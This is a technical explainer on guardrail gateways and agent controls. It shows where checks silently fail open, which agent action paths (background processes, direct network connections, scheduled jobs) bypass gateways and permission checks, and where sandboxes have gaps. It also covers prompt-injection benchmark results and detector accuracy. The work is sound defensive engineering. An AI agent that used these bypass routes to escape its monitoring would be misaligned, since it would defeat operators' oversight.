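If no guardrail ran, `verdicts` is empty, no verdict equals "block", and the request goes through. A stricter gateway would keep a list of the guardrails that each request requires and refuse the request unless every one of them has given permission:

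```python
if any(verdicts.get(name) not in ("allow", "transform")
       for name in required):
    refuse()
```

With this rule, the call-type mismatch would have blocked every chat request on the first day, and somebody would have fixed it within hours. The list of required guardrails has to come from the operator's configuration, not from the code that selects guardrails for a request. Otherwise a fault in that code, like the one with model-level guardrails, would remove the guardrail's name from both the required list and the selected list. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults follows the same logic by denying access unless a check grants it.

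Even the stricter rule would have missed the Responses API fault, because a detector that received an empty payload could still return "allow". Catching the fault would require each verdict to also record how much text the detector checked. A gateway could then refuse a request containing 800 characters of text if the detector had checked none of them.

When several guardrails apply to a request, LiteLLM's log combines their results into one status, and "success" outranks "not run". If one check succeeds and another does not run, the combined status is "success", so an alert should use the record for each guardrail.

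If an operator sets `on_buffer_exceeded` to `fail_open`, AISIX sends streamed answers larger than the buffer (256 KiB by default) without a complete scan. It does not record this as a bypass because the operator chose that setting.

#### Reject settings that have no effect

The simplest remedy is for the software to reject any setting it cannot carry out. LiteLLM has moved toward this by checking guardrail names, modes and callbacks, but the first version of Han's pull request for Llama Stack accepted a `guardrails` parameter and ignored it.

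With strict validation, one typing error can keep a gateway from starting. If a LiteLLM gateway is already running and an administrator edits a guardrail to use a search pattern that does not compile, LiteLLM returns an error and keeps enforcing the previous configuration. At startup, stopping with a clear error is reasonable because there may be no previous configuration to fall back on, and an operator who restarts a gateway is usually watching.

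#### Refuse routes that no guardrail covers

A gateway could also refuse requests on any route where the operator's required guardrails do not run. LiteLLM 1.101.0rc1 disables by default one group of pass-through routes, which relay WebSocket connections to OpenAI. In the same release, the integration with Google's Model Armor refuses by default any streamed answer that it cannot assemble for scanning. It previously forwarded such answers.

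Applying this rule everywhere would break applications that use uncovered routes for harmless work, such as uploading a product catalogue, unless the operator exempted those routes by name. Naming them is extra work, but it gives the operator a written list of the places where no check runs. An empty `guardrails` block or an empty field in a usage record does not provide such a list.

#### Share one extractor

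If every guardrail has its own code for finding text, each new API format requires a change to every guardrail, and somebody will probably forget one. Shared code let LiteLLM repair eight integrations in a single change. But the fault had also affected all eight, so an operator who used two of them to catch each other's mistakes would have lost both.

How the extractor handles content it doesn't recognise therefore matters more than whether guardrails share an extractor. If LiteLLM's code had raised an error for an unrecognised item, the first Responses request would have exposed the gap. API7's objection to raising errors in AISIX is fair, because providers often add event types and most are harmless. A gateway can instead send the whole unrecognised item to the detector as plain text, as AISIX already does on its pass-through routes. This will sometimes cause false alarms on field names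 or identifiers, but operators notice those much sooner than missing checks.

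## Actions that never reach a check

In the faults above, the text passed through a gateway that could have checked it, but an agent can also act without sending anything through the gateway. Suppose the shop gives an internal agent a tool that runs scripts, and an employee asks for a sales report. The model writes a script, the agent framework runs it, and the script mistakenly uploads the customer list to an outside charting service. A guardrail on the model's answer could have checked the script, but the upload goes straight from the script to the internet.

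Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how many of an agent's actions a control evaluates. Their study, from November 2026, lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and eight designs for placing a control. Each action has one of three outcomes:

- **Checked:** the control evaluated the action and allowed or denied it.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without the control evaluating it.
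- **Prevented:** something outside the control's policy, such as a network block, stopped the action.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Five of the paths are ordinary ways to run a tool: inside the agent's process, as a separate program, or through a tool server that the framework reaches over HTTP, standard input and output, or another local channel. The other ten include direct network connections, background processes, scheduled jobs, and work delegated to another agent.

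| Where the control sits | What it can inspect | Paths it can always check |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 |
| Gateway in front of HTTP tool servers | Contents and headers of the tool calls it forwards | 1 |
| The same gateway, with other outgoing traffic blocked | The same | 1 |
| The same again, with every tool server behind the gateway | The same | 3 |
| Agent framework's permission checks | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
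| Permission checks plus a gateway for HTTP tool servers | Both of the above | 5 |
| Policy code inside the agent's process | Argument values | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network, so a control in the kernel can cover many paths.

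The next table shows the predicted outcomes for nine of the 15 paths. "Depends" means that the outcome varies with the setup.

| Path | Gateway alone | Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Framework's permission checks | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the agent's process | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Separate program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
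| HTTP tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server over standard input and output | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Direct operation outside any tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Background process | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
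| Job handed to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |

Adding a gateway to the framework's permission checks changes none of the 15 predictions. The gateway provides more detail, such as headers, about calls the framework already checks, but it covers no new path. Five paths bypass every design outside the kernel, so combining those designs does not cover them.

Most deployed products use the narrower designs. Toyoda and colleagues used documentation and source code to place LiteLLM, Portkey, AISIX and Envoy AI Gateway among the gateways without a network block. LiteLLM can also cover local tool servers if the operator enables them. They place NeMo Guardrails inside the agent's process.

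The study puts a proxy that forwards only model calls in the same category as no control. This underrates gateways like the shop's, because a guardrail that holds the model's answer can block a tool call before the framework receives it. But the guardrail checks only the call the model wrote, so in the sales report example it would have to recognise the upload from the script's code.

### What happened when the actions ran

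guardscope works in two stages. It begins with a control's source code. For each path, the analysis lists what the control would have to intercept and looks for code that does so. The result is a prediction that the control can check the path, cannot check it, can check it under some conditions, or that the code leaves the answer uncertain.

guardscope then runs a real agent framework through 15 fixed actions. No model takes part, so every run performs the same actions. Seven are tool calls. The other eight write files, start processes, read credentials or connect directly to the network. A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel, and guardscope compares that record with the control's own log. If the log reports a denial but the sensor shows that the action took effect, guardscope reports the discrepancy instead of trusting the log.

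The results matched the predictions for the kinds of action tested, except that the kernel tool covered less than its position allows:

- A gateway alone checked only the calls to HTTP tool servers.
- Blocking other outgoing traffic also prevented both direct network actions.
- The framework's permission checks plus a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any evaluation.
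- ActPlane, a tool that enforces rules in the kernel, checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls.

A kernel-level control can check only the operations it has hooks for. ActPlane's hooks did not cover the tool calls, and a documented gap caused it to miss one of the network actions. It was also hard to deploy, because version 0.1.8 loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested.

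The last two setups each checked seven actions, with no overlap, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. Blocking other outgoing traffic would have prevented the remaining one, a network action. The researchers did not test this combination, but the lack of overlap supports their advice to combine controls in the framework and the kernel.

These counts come from one small workload. The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, and the predictions for the other 11 are based only on analysis. The researchers tested one of the five paths that only a kernel control might check. The results do not seem to depend on the framework or the hardware, since the gateway gave the same counts with two agent frameworks, and several designs gave the same counts on two types of processor.

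An action marked "checked" may still have been wrongly allowed or blocked. The gateway runs mostly used Microsoft's open-source agent governance toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed".

### More actions, less detail

In the sales report example, a check in the framework receives the name of the script tool, its arguments and the conversation. This information shows that the employee asked for a report, but not what the script does once it starts. A check in the kernel can detect that a program read the customer file and then opened a connection to an outside address, but not whether the employee wanted that. It also receives events from every other program on the machine, so someone has to pick out the agent's events.

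A kernel check can therefore enforce a fixed prohibition, such as "this program may never open the payroll file", but it has no basis for decisions that depend on the user's request. For this reason, the specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) forbids vendors from claiming conformance based on kernel monitoring alone.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to bring some of the missing context into the kernel. An agent reads a project's written instructions and turns them into precise rules before or during the task. ActPlane then tracks where data goes. A process that reads the customer file gets a label, and the files it writes and the programs it starts inherit that label. A rule can block any labelled process from connecting to an outside address, so the shop could stop the upload without anyone reading the script.

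ActPlane's evaluation used 190 simulated coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three alternatives that work on tool calls (a language model filter, pattern matching, and data-flow tracking between tools) detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call, but the three alternatives detected almost no violations inside programs that looked harmless from outside.

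ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules, mostly because the generated rules were too broad. The alternatives made 24 to 28 such errors. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by only 1.9%.

Much of the benefit came from explaining the denial. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when ActPlane's message named the broken rule and explained how to comply, but after 31.4% when the agent received only the operating system's generic error. A tool guardrail that rejects a call with a message gives the model the same kind of help, whereas a bare kernel error may lead the agent to try another way.

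The kernel still cannot enforce many rules. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 policies in the agent instruction files of 64 software projects. ActPlane's hooks could enforce 45% of them. Another 38% required reading file contents, and the remaining 17% concerned only matters such as how the agent explains its work. The shop's phone-number mask also depends on content, so it belongs in a guardrail interface.

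Even a control that checks every action can miss a harmful combination. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a database and to post to Slack. The toolkit permits each action separately, so it would not stop the agent from posting the customer list to a public channel. ActPlane's labels address this kind of case if someone has written a rule about where customer data may go.

### What a sandbox adds

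A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that a process can reach. Running the script in a sandbox without internet access would block the upload, even if nobody had anticipated it and no detector recognised it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, permission rules check a command's text before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running command and every process it starts. The sandbox's limits therefore hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

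Sandboxes also miss some actions. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file tools, MCP servers or command hooks. It is off by default. If it is turned on but cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the operator sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that another agent, IronClaw, sandboxes tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server.

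Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes these gaps but takes more setup. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, and the extra setup may explain this.

The protection a network restriction gives depends on which destinations it permits. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any permitted network access can still leak data the agent can read. Claude Code's network filter allows or blocks connections by domain and does not inspect encrypted traffic by default. If the shop permits a popular file-hosting site because the agent downloads software from it, the script might be able to upload the customer list there. Permitting only a few destinations the shop controls is much safer.

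The operator can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends separating the framework, which handles approvals and audit logs, from the environment where the model's commands run. If only the framework holds the key to the shop's payment service, a script in the sandbox cannot issue a refund without going through the refund function, where the tool guardrail runs.

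A sandbox cannot decide whether a permitted action is appropriate. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) notes that a shell inside a container can still execute the wrong command. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confinement, which limits what an agent can do, from authorisation, which decides whether it should do it. The paper proposes a system that handles both at the edge of a small virtual machine.

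KAIROS releases actions that the operator's policy clearly permits and refuses those it forbids. It can hold uncertain actions while the agent keeps working, and a language model or a person then decides on them using the record of what the agent did next. For example, KAIROS writes a suspicious file to a temporary copy that only the agent can see. If a program in that file later tries to send a private key to an outside server, KAIROS refuses the connection under the policy and can discard the file. KAIROS cannot postpone every decision, because when the agent needs the reply to a network request, someone has to approve or refuse the request before it goes out.

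On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. A stricter version that refused every uncertain action was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of these tasks, so most of the practical benefit came from KAIROS's ability to wait.

These results assume that an agent under attack does not disguise where its data came from. If it does, the virtual machine still confines its actions, but KAIROS may release the wrong ones. Hempel and colleagues also leave out harm from the agent's written replies, so the shop would still need an output guardrail for what customers read.

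## What one interface can guarantee when models differ

The shop's output guardrail protects a customer only if the gateway calls it, the detector returns a verdict, the verdict is correct, and the gateway enforces it. A common interface can guarantee only some of these conditions for every model behind it.

| Promise | How the shop could lose it | Can the interface guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway calls the check | A request takes a route with no hook | Yes, for traffic that goes through the gateway |
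| The check completes | The detector times out | No, but the gateway can refuse content that has no verdict |
| The judgement is correct | The detector mistakes a threat for a joke | No, except for rules that ordinary code can decide |
| The gateway enforces the verdict | The gateway logs a block but sends the answer anyway | Yes |

The code that calls a check and acts on its verdict works the same way however accurate the detector is. A gateway cannot guarantee that a detector on another machine will respond, but a gateway that fails closed can ensure that nothing passes without a verdict.

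An interface can't guarantee that a verdict is correct, because a mistaken "allow" looks exactly like a correct one. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to predict whether a guardrail's verdict is right. On a kind of data absent from its training, a lightweight version was 14.4 points more accurate than simply trusting the detector Granite Guardian, but only 1.2 points more accurate than trusting GPT-OSS. The second model also makes mistakes, so adding it doesn't guarantee correctness either.

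### How the losses multiply

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 harmful requests. 95% of them go through a hook, 99% of the checks complete, and the detector recognises 90% of the harmful requests it judges. The gateway enforces every block but lets a request through when its check fails. The share it stops is:

`0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85`

About 154 harmful requests get through. Of these, 50 never reach a hook, about 10 reach a check that fails, and 94 reach the detector, which classifies them as safe.

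A detector's benchmark score covers only the 90%. Even a perfect detector would stop no more than 94% of harmful requests. Covering every route with the existing detector would raise the total from 85% to 89%, and failing closed would add only about one point. These averages assume that harmful requests are spread evenly. Someone who finds the route without a hook can send every request through it, and the detector would stop none of them.

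### A new detector is a new policy

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library puts several detectors behind one `valid` flag. Its pages *Llama Guard*, *OpenAI Moderation* and *ShieldGemma* show how much the flag's meaning varies.

| | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse | 13 categories of hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit acts | Violations of one policy that the operator writes |
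| What it returns | "safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | A flag and a score for each category | The probability that the answer is "Yes, this violates the policy" |
| When `valid` is false | The reply contains "unsafe" | OpenAI flags the text, or any score exceeds 0.5 | The probability is at least 0.5 |
| What the wrapper can judge | A prompt, or an answer in the context of its prompt | One text at a time | A prompt only |

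The shop's application could use the same line of code with all three, refusing a request if `valid` is false. But if the shop replaces Llama Guard with OpenAI's service, it loses the category that specifically covers misuse of its script tool, and such a request is blocked only if it also fits another category, such as illicit. If the shop chooses ShieldGemma and copies the sample policy, which prohibits hate speech, allowing a request for stolen card numbers would be correct under that policy.

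The same 0.5 threshold is also stricter with some models than with others. OpenAI's wrapper applies it to the highest of 13 scores, while ShieldGemma's applies it to a single probability. In any-guardrail's own tests, ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 10.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the XSTest dataset, compared with 2.8% for Llama Guard.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested the effect of changing the guard model while keeping the main model fixed. With GPT-5 as the guard, the system stopped 62.5% of unsafe cases and refused 5.9% of harmless ones. With GPT-4o, it stopped 53.6% of unsafe cases and refused 3.7% of harmless ones.

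Whether a verdict is correct also depends on whose definition of unsafe is used. Qwen3Guard, a detector from Alibaba, has a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) compares the modes using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of violations a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Switching the 4-billion-parameter version from strict to loose raised F1 from 69.5 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat dataset and lowered it from 90.8 to 76.3 on the Aegis dataset. The model's weights were the same each time, but the datasets label borderline content differently.

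A detector's overall score can also hide poor performance in some risk categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that detectors' performance varies widely between categories and that they tend to miss violations rather than raise false alarms. An operator who swaps detectors should therefore compare them on each category the policy needs. The interface could require the operator to match each of those categories to one the new detector supports, and refuse to start if any has no match. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains a detector to work with categories absent from its training data. This lets an operator keep one policy, but correct enforcement still depends on how well the detector interprets it.

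### Replies that a framework cannot read

A new detector can also break the guarantee that the check completes. NVIDIA's safety models alone use at least three output formats. The model in NVIDIA's *nemotron safety guard deployment* returns JSON and may generate up to 50 tokens. The one in NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning deployment* can reason before writing "harmful" or "unharmful", and may generate up to 400 tokens. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety returns separate lines for the user's message, the model's answer and the categories, according to NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety*.

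Each format needs its own parser. A search for "harmful" would also match the second model's "unharmful" and block everything. If an operator turned on reasoning but kept the 50-token limit, the model might run out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

This is why NeMo Guardrails needed the Nemotron 3.5 fix that NVIDIA released in version 0.24.1. An operator could have replaced the detector without changing the hook, the rail or the application, but would still have needed a new release of the framework to read the detector's verdict.

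Wrappers in the same library can also handle an unreadable reply in opposite ways. As described earlier, the Llama Guard wrapper in any-guardrail accepts any reply that doesn't contain the word "unsafe". The library's *nemotron content safety* wrapper fails closed and records a parsing failure when it finds no verdict. A shared result type therefore doesn't guarantee that wrappers handle failures the same way, unless the library tests every wrapper for this.

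### A new main model

Replacing the main model changes what reaches the detector. A chat template turns a list of messages into the single text that a model reads, with markers showing who wrote each part. Model families use different templates and different formats for tool calls and reasoning. The inference engine has to convert the tool calls and reasoning into the fields that a framework expects.

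In vLLM, the operator chooses the converters. In *Impossible to deploy using vLLM 0.20.0*, hdnh2006 posted a command that sets both the reasoning parser and the tool-call parser to `gemma4` for a Gemma 4 model. If the shop kept those settings with a model from another family, a tool call might stay in the answer as plain text. The framework would then run neither the tool nor its guardrail, so the customer wouldn't get a refund, though the shop would lose no money.

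Reasoning is riskier because the parser affects which text the same output guardrail checks. The right parser puts reasoning in a separate field, which the guardrail may ignore. If the parser is wrong, reasoning may end up in the answer, where the guardrail checks it and the customer reads it. NeMo Guardrails has needed several changes to handle such differences. In version 0.19.0, NVIDIA added support for how LangChain 1.x represents reasoning and tool calls, and in version 0.24.0 it fixed the handling of replies that contain only reasoning.

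There is another gap when the main model accepts images. If a customer sends a photo of a broken parcel, Llama Guard 3 can check only the accompanying text. Llama Guard 4 can check images too, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, but any-guardrail does not support it, partly because the wrapper's `validate()` function accepts only text.

The main model also determines how much harmful text the detector has to catch. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, can change that amount. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7% of harmful medical requests, down from 37.3%. If the model answered all the others, the same guardrail, stopping 85% of harmful answers, would let through about 104 harmful answers per 1,000 requests instead of 94. Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more often at 4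 bits, although that may be an error in the classifier that counted refusals.

#### Six models on three agent frameworks

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of the model with that of the framework by running six models through 580 scenarios on LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara. The tasks included customer service, email and finance, and 182 scenarios contained problems such as missing data or injected instructions. An agent passed only if both its answer and its tool calls were correct.

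Average scores ranged from 63.0 to 74.8, but no model's average varied by more than 3.7 points between frameworks. The researchers conclude that the framework has little effect, which is true of the averages but not of every task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86.0 on email tasks in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain, so an operator who changes frameworks should still test the agent on the tasks it will perform.

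The models also failed in different ways. About 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures were missing tool calls, while DeepSeek-V3.2 more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call. A hook on tool calls can stop a wrong call, but it doesn't run when the model fails to make one.

Naik and colleagues then added three guardrails to LlamaIndex that check each proposed call for bad arguments, skipped steps and irrelevance. If a call fails a check, the agent gets feedback and up to two retries before the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails fixed 30 of 151 failures but caused 2 of 429 successes to fail. Scores rose by 2.8 to 7.7 points across all six models.

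The paper calls these checks rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes all three judgements. The same model helped write the scenarios and scored the results, so the guardrails and the scorer may share mistakes that make the gain look larger. However, the scorer agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose product was one of the three platforms.

### The same detector in other languages and on other engines

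A detector's accuracy varies with the language, even if the shop changes neither model. Wang and Li tested detectors on ToxicChat in English and in Chinese translation.

| Detector | F1 in English | F1 in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 | 51.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose mode | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| OpenGuardrails | 79.1 | 84.8 |

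Wang and Li built the last detector, so its result needs more caution than the others. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests detectors on African languages, also found that every model family scored highest in English.

The models also support different languages. Llama Guard 3 covers Italian and Portuguese, which Nemotron 3.5 does not, while Nemotron 3.5 covers Mandarin, Japanese and Arabic. NVIDIA added refusals in the user's language to NeMo Guardrails 0.20.0, but these rely on a separate language-detection package, so a refusal in a given language doesn't show that the guardrail model detects unsafe content in that language.

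The main model and the detector may be weak in different languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of main models and found that 22 were more vulnerable to harmful requests in English than in languages with little training data. An operator therefore has to test the two models together in each language.

The inference engine can also change a model's output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared the same models at the same precision on five engines and a reference implementation. One reasoning model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 points, and its vulnerability to jailbreak prompts by 8.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2 on the reference and 74.3 on Ollama. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) explains that Ollama uses its own model files and tokenizer. *Inference for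 Reasoning Models* (2026) found that replacing only the code that computes attention within a single engine changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

These engine studies tested main models. A detector that gives a short verdict is probably less affected by the choice of engine, because small numerical differences accumulate as a model writes. Pape and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B's output diverge from the reference as early as the 12th token, but Llama Guard's verdict usually ends before then. A detector that reasons for hundreds of tokens has many more chances to diverge and reach a different verdict.

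Quantization had little effect on detectors in the available tests. Red Hat AI found that the original Llama Guard 4 caught 77.6% of the harmful prompts in a dataset called AART, while an 8-bit floating-point version caught 77.5% and a 4-bit version caught 76.1%. But these tests used vLLM 0.15.0 with extra bug fixes that Red Hat AI expects only later versions to include, so an operator on an older version without them may get different results.

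### Detectors that meet an unfamiliar format

Most detectors are trained on single prompts and answers, but an agent framework may send them a record of many steps. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one detector for all these formats. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets and presented each in several formats, such as a prompt, an answer, a conversation, or the steps of one or more agents. They then fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on these examples.

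The training aims to make the detector label each version correctly, represent versions of the same case similarly, and report a realistic confidence. For the last goal, the training compares the detector's confidence in one version with the average probability it gives to the correct label in the others. Suppose its confidence is 95% for the prompt, but its probabilities for the correct label are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% in the other four versions. These average 60%, so the training penalises the 35-point gap. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence because a detector with low confidence can refer the case to a person.

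Pham and colleagues tested the result on agent records and on written policies. Each cell gives F1, then the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between a detector's confidence and its accuracy.

| Detector | Agent records (ATBench) | Written policies (PolicyGuardBench) | Written policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
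| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

PolicyGuard is the best of these on one benchmark and nearly useless on agent records. An interface would pass it both kinds of text through the same hook and get back a correctly formatted verdict each time. UniGuard is more consistent, and its scores on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed. However, its training cases are synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim it handles new tools or new kinds of harm.

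The calibration error matters to any policy that uses a confidence threshold. If the shop sent its staff only the verdicts below 90% confidence, they would never see AgentDoG's wrong verdicts with 90% confidence or higher.

Harmless extra text can also mislead a detector. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added Wikipedia articles to the text that detectors judged and found that this pushed verdicts towards "safe", so the detectors missed some unsafe requests. An interface cannot guarantee correct verdicts, but it can avoid this problem by sending the customer's question separately from the help articles.

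### Requirements that code can decide

For some requirements, the interface can promise a correct judgement after all, because no model has to make it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the policies of three agents: an airline assistant, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Of 126 requirements, ordinary code could enforce 93. They used six types of rule, which the shop could apply as follows:

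| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation | Refund an order only if it belongs to the logged-in customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject a tool call with an unknown field |
| Temporal logic | Block refunds until the order lookup has succeeded |
| Information flow | Keep other customers' addresses away from the agent |
| User confirmation | Show a fixed confirmation question before cancelling an order |
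| Response template | State the refunded amount in fixed wording |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. The other 5 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take the most work to build.

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the rules. The agents had the full policy in their prompts both times.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules |
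|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

A stronger model reduced the airline agent's violations from 52% to 20%, and the rules reduced them to zero with either model. The design guaranteed the zero because the same rules counted and blocked violations, so the result can't be used to detect mistakes in the rules. The increases in task success are more informative, although the two for the airline were too small to rule out chance. They probably occurred because a blocked call returns an explanation, which lets the agent try something else.

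To enforce one of the study's rules, the cancellation tool checks who owns a ticket by comparing the owner's ID with a user ID supplied by the model. A request from somebody else could pass this check if the model supplied the owner's ID. The shop should take the customer's identity from the login session, which the model cannot change.

The other 33 requirements fall into four groups: tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, and common sense. For example, code cannot reliably decide whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. An operator can use a stricter rule, such as requiring the exact word "compensation", but that will frustrate customers who say "money back". The medical policy is the least certain part of the evidence because a language model generated it.

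Before using any such rule, an operator has to write down a requirement that code can test. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety benchmarks and found that 61% stated no requirements.

### Adding more checks

For requirements that need a detector, the shop might run several and block a message if any of them objects. Suppose it runs five, and each wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and misses 10% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a harmless message is:

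`1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096`

The shop would refuse 96 of every 1,000 harmless messages instead of 20, but it would miss almost no harmful ones. It could reduce the false alarms by requiring three of the five to agree.

| Setup | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2% | 10% |
| Five, independent errors, any one blocks | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Five, independent errors, three must agree | 0.008% | 0.9% |
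| Five, identical errors, either rule | 2% | 10% |

Real detectors' errors partly overlap, and the overlap may differ between false alarms and missed harmful messages. If five detectors flag different harmless messages but miss the same harmful ones, the shop gets a 9.6% false alarm rate and no more protection than one detector would give.

Studies of other tasks suggest that shared errors are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

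Detectors may also fail together because many are built on the same few base models. Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, and NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 content safety* describes that detector as a fine-tuned Gemma 3, so an operator running both is still relying on one model family. Comparing their verdicts would not reveal every shared mistake, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that consistent shared errors produce no contradiction.

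*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes sending each input to the one detector built for its type of threat. This keeps the false alarms of five detectors from adding up, but a router that misclassifies the threat will send the input to the wrong detector. For refunds, one detector and a rule that reads the order database may protect the shop better than five detectors, because the rule is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

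## How operators and outsiders test that protection works

A rule that reads the order database protects the shop's refunds only while the software calls it. If an upgrade removes the call, refunds go through as usual and no customer complains. The configuration file stays the same, so the shop needs evidence from the running system.

### What the gateway records

LiteLLM's response header and its optional `guardrail_information` list show which guardrails ran on a request. According to LiteLLM's quick-start guide, only the JSON value `true` turns the list on. A test script that sends the text `"true"` or the number 1 gets a response without the list, and should count the missing list as a failed test. Streamed responses also lack the list, but operators can find records of the same form in LiteLLM's logs.

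An implausibly short duration in one of these records can be a sign that a check did nothing. In LiteLLM's sample, Aporia, a detector which the gateway calls over the network, succeeds in about 0.2 milliseconds. Network calls usually take longer, so the sample probably comes from a setup with no real detector. An operator who sees such figures in production should check whether any text reached the detector.

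Alerts should also fire when the records stop arriving. According to LiteLLM's release notes for 1.101.0rc1, guardrail records no longer go to one of its log destinations, and operators need to change any saved views built on them. A dashboard counting blocked requests from that destination would have dropped to zero after the upgrade, although the guardrails still ran. An operator could easily mistake that drop for a lack of requests that needed blocking.

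Detailed records can also leak secrets. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its guardrail logs could contain API keys in plain text. When a custom guardrail returned the whole request, including its headers, LiteLLM copied it unchanged into its logs and traces, where anyone with access could read the keys. LiteLLM has since fixed the fault, but a custom guardrail should still return only its verdict and a short reason.

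A gateway with every guardrail turned off can still answer health checks on time, so passing them doesn't show that protection works. In outages that LiteLLM described in April 2026, a lost database connection froze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds. The gateway stopped answering its health check, so Kubernetes killed and restarted it.

### A harmless request that the policy must refuse

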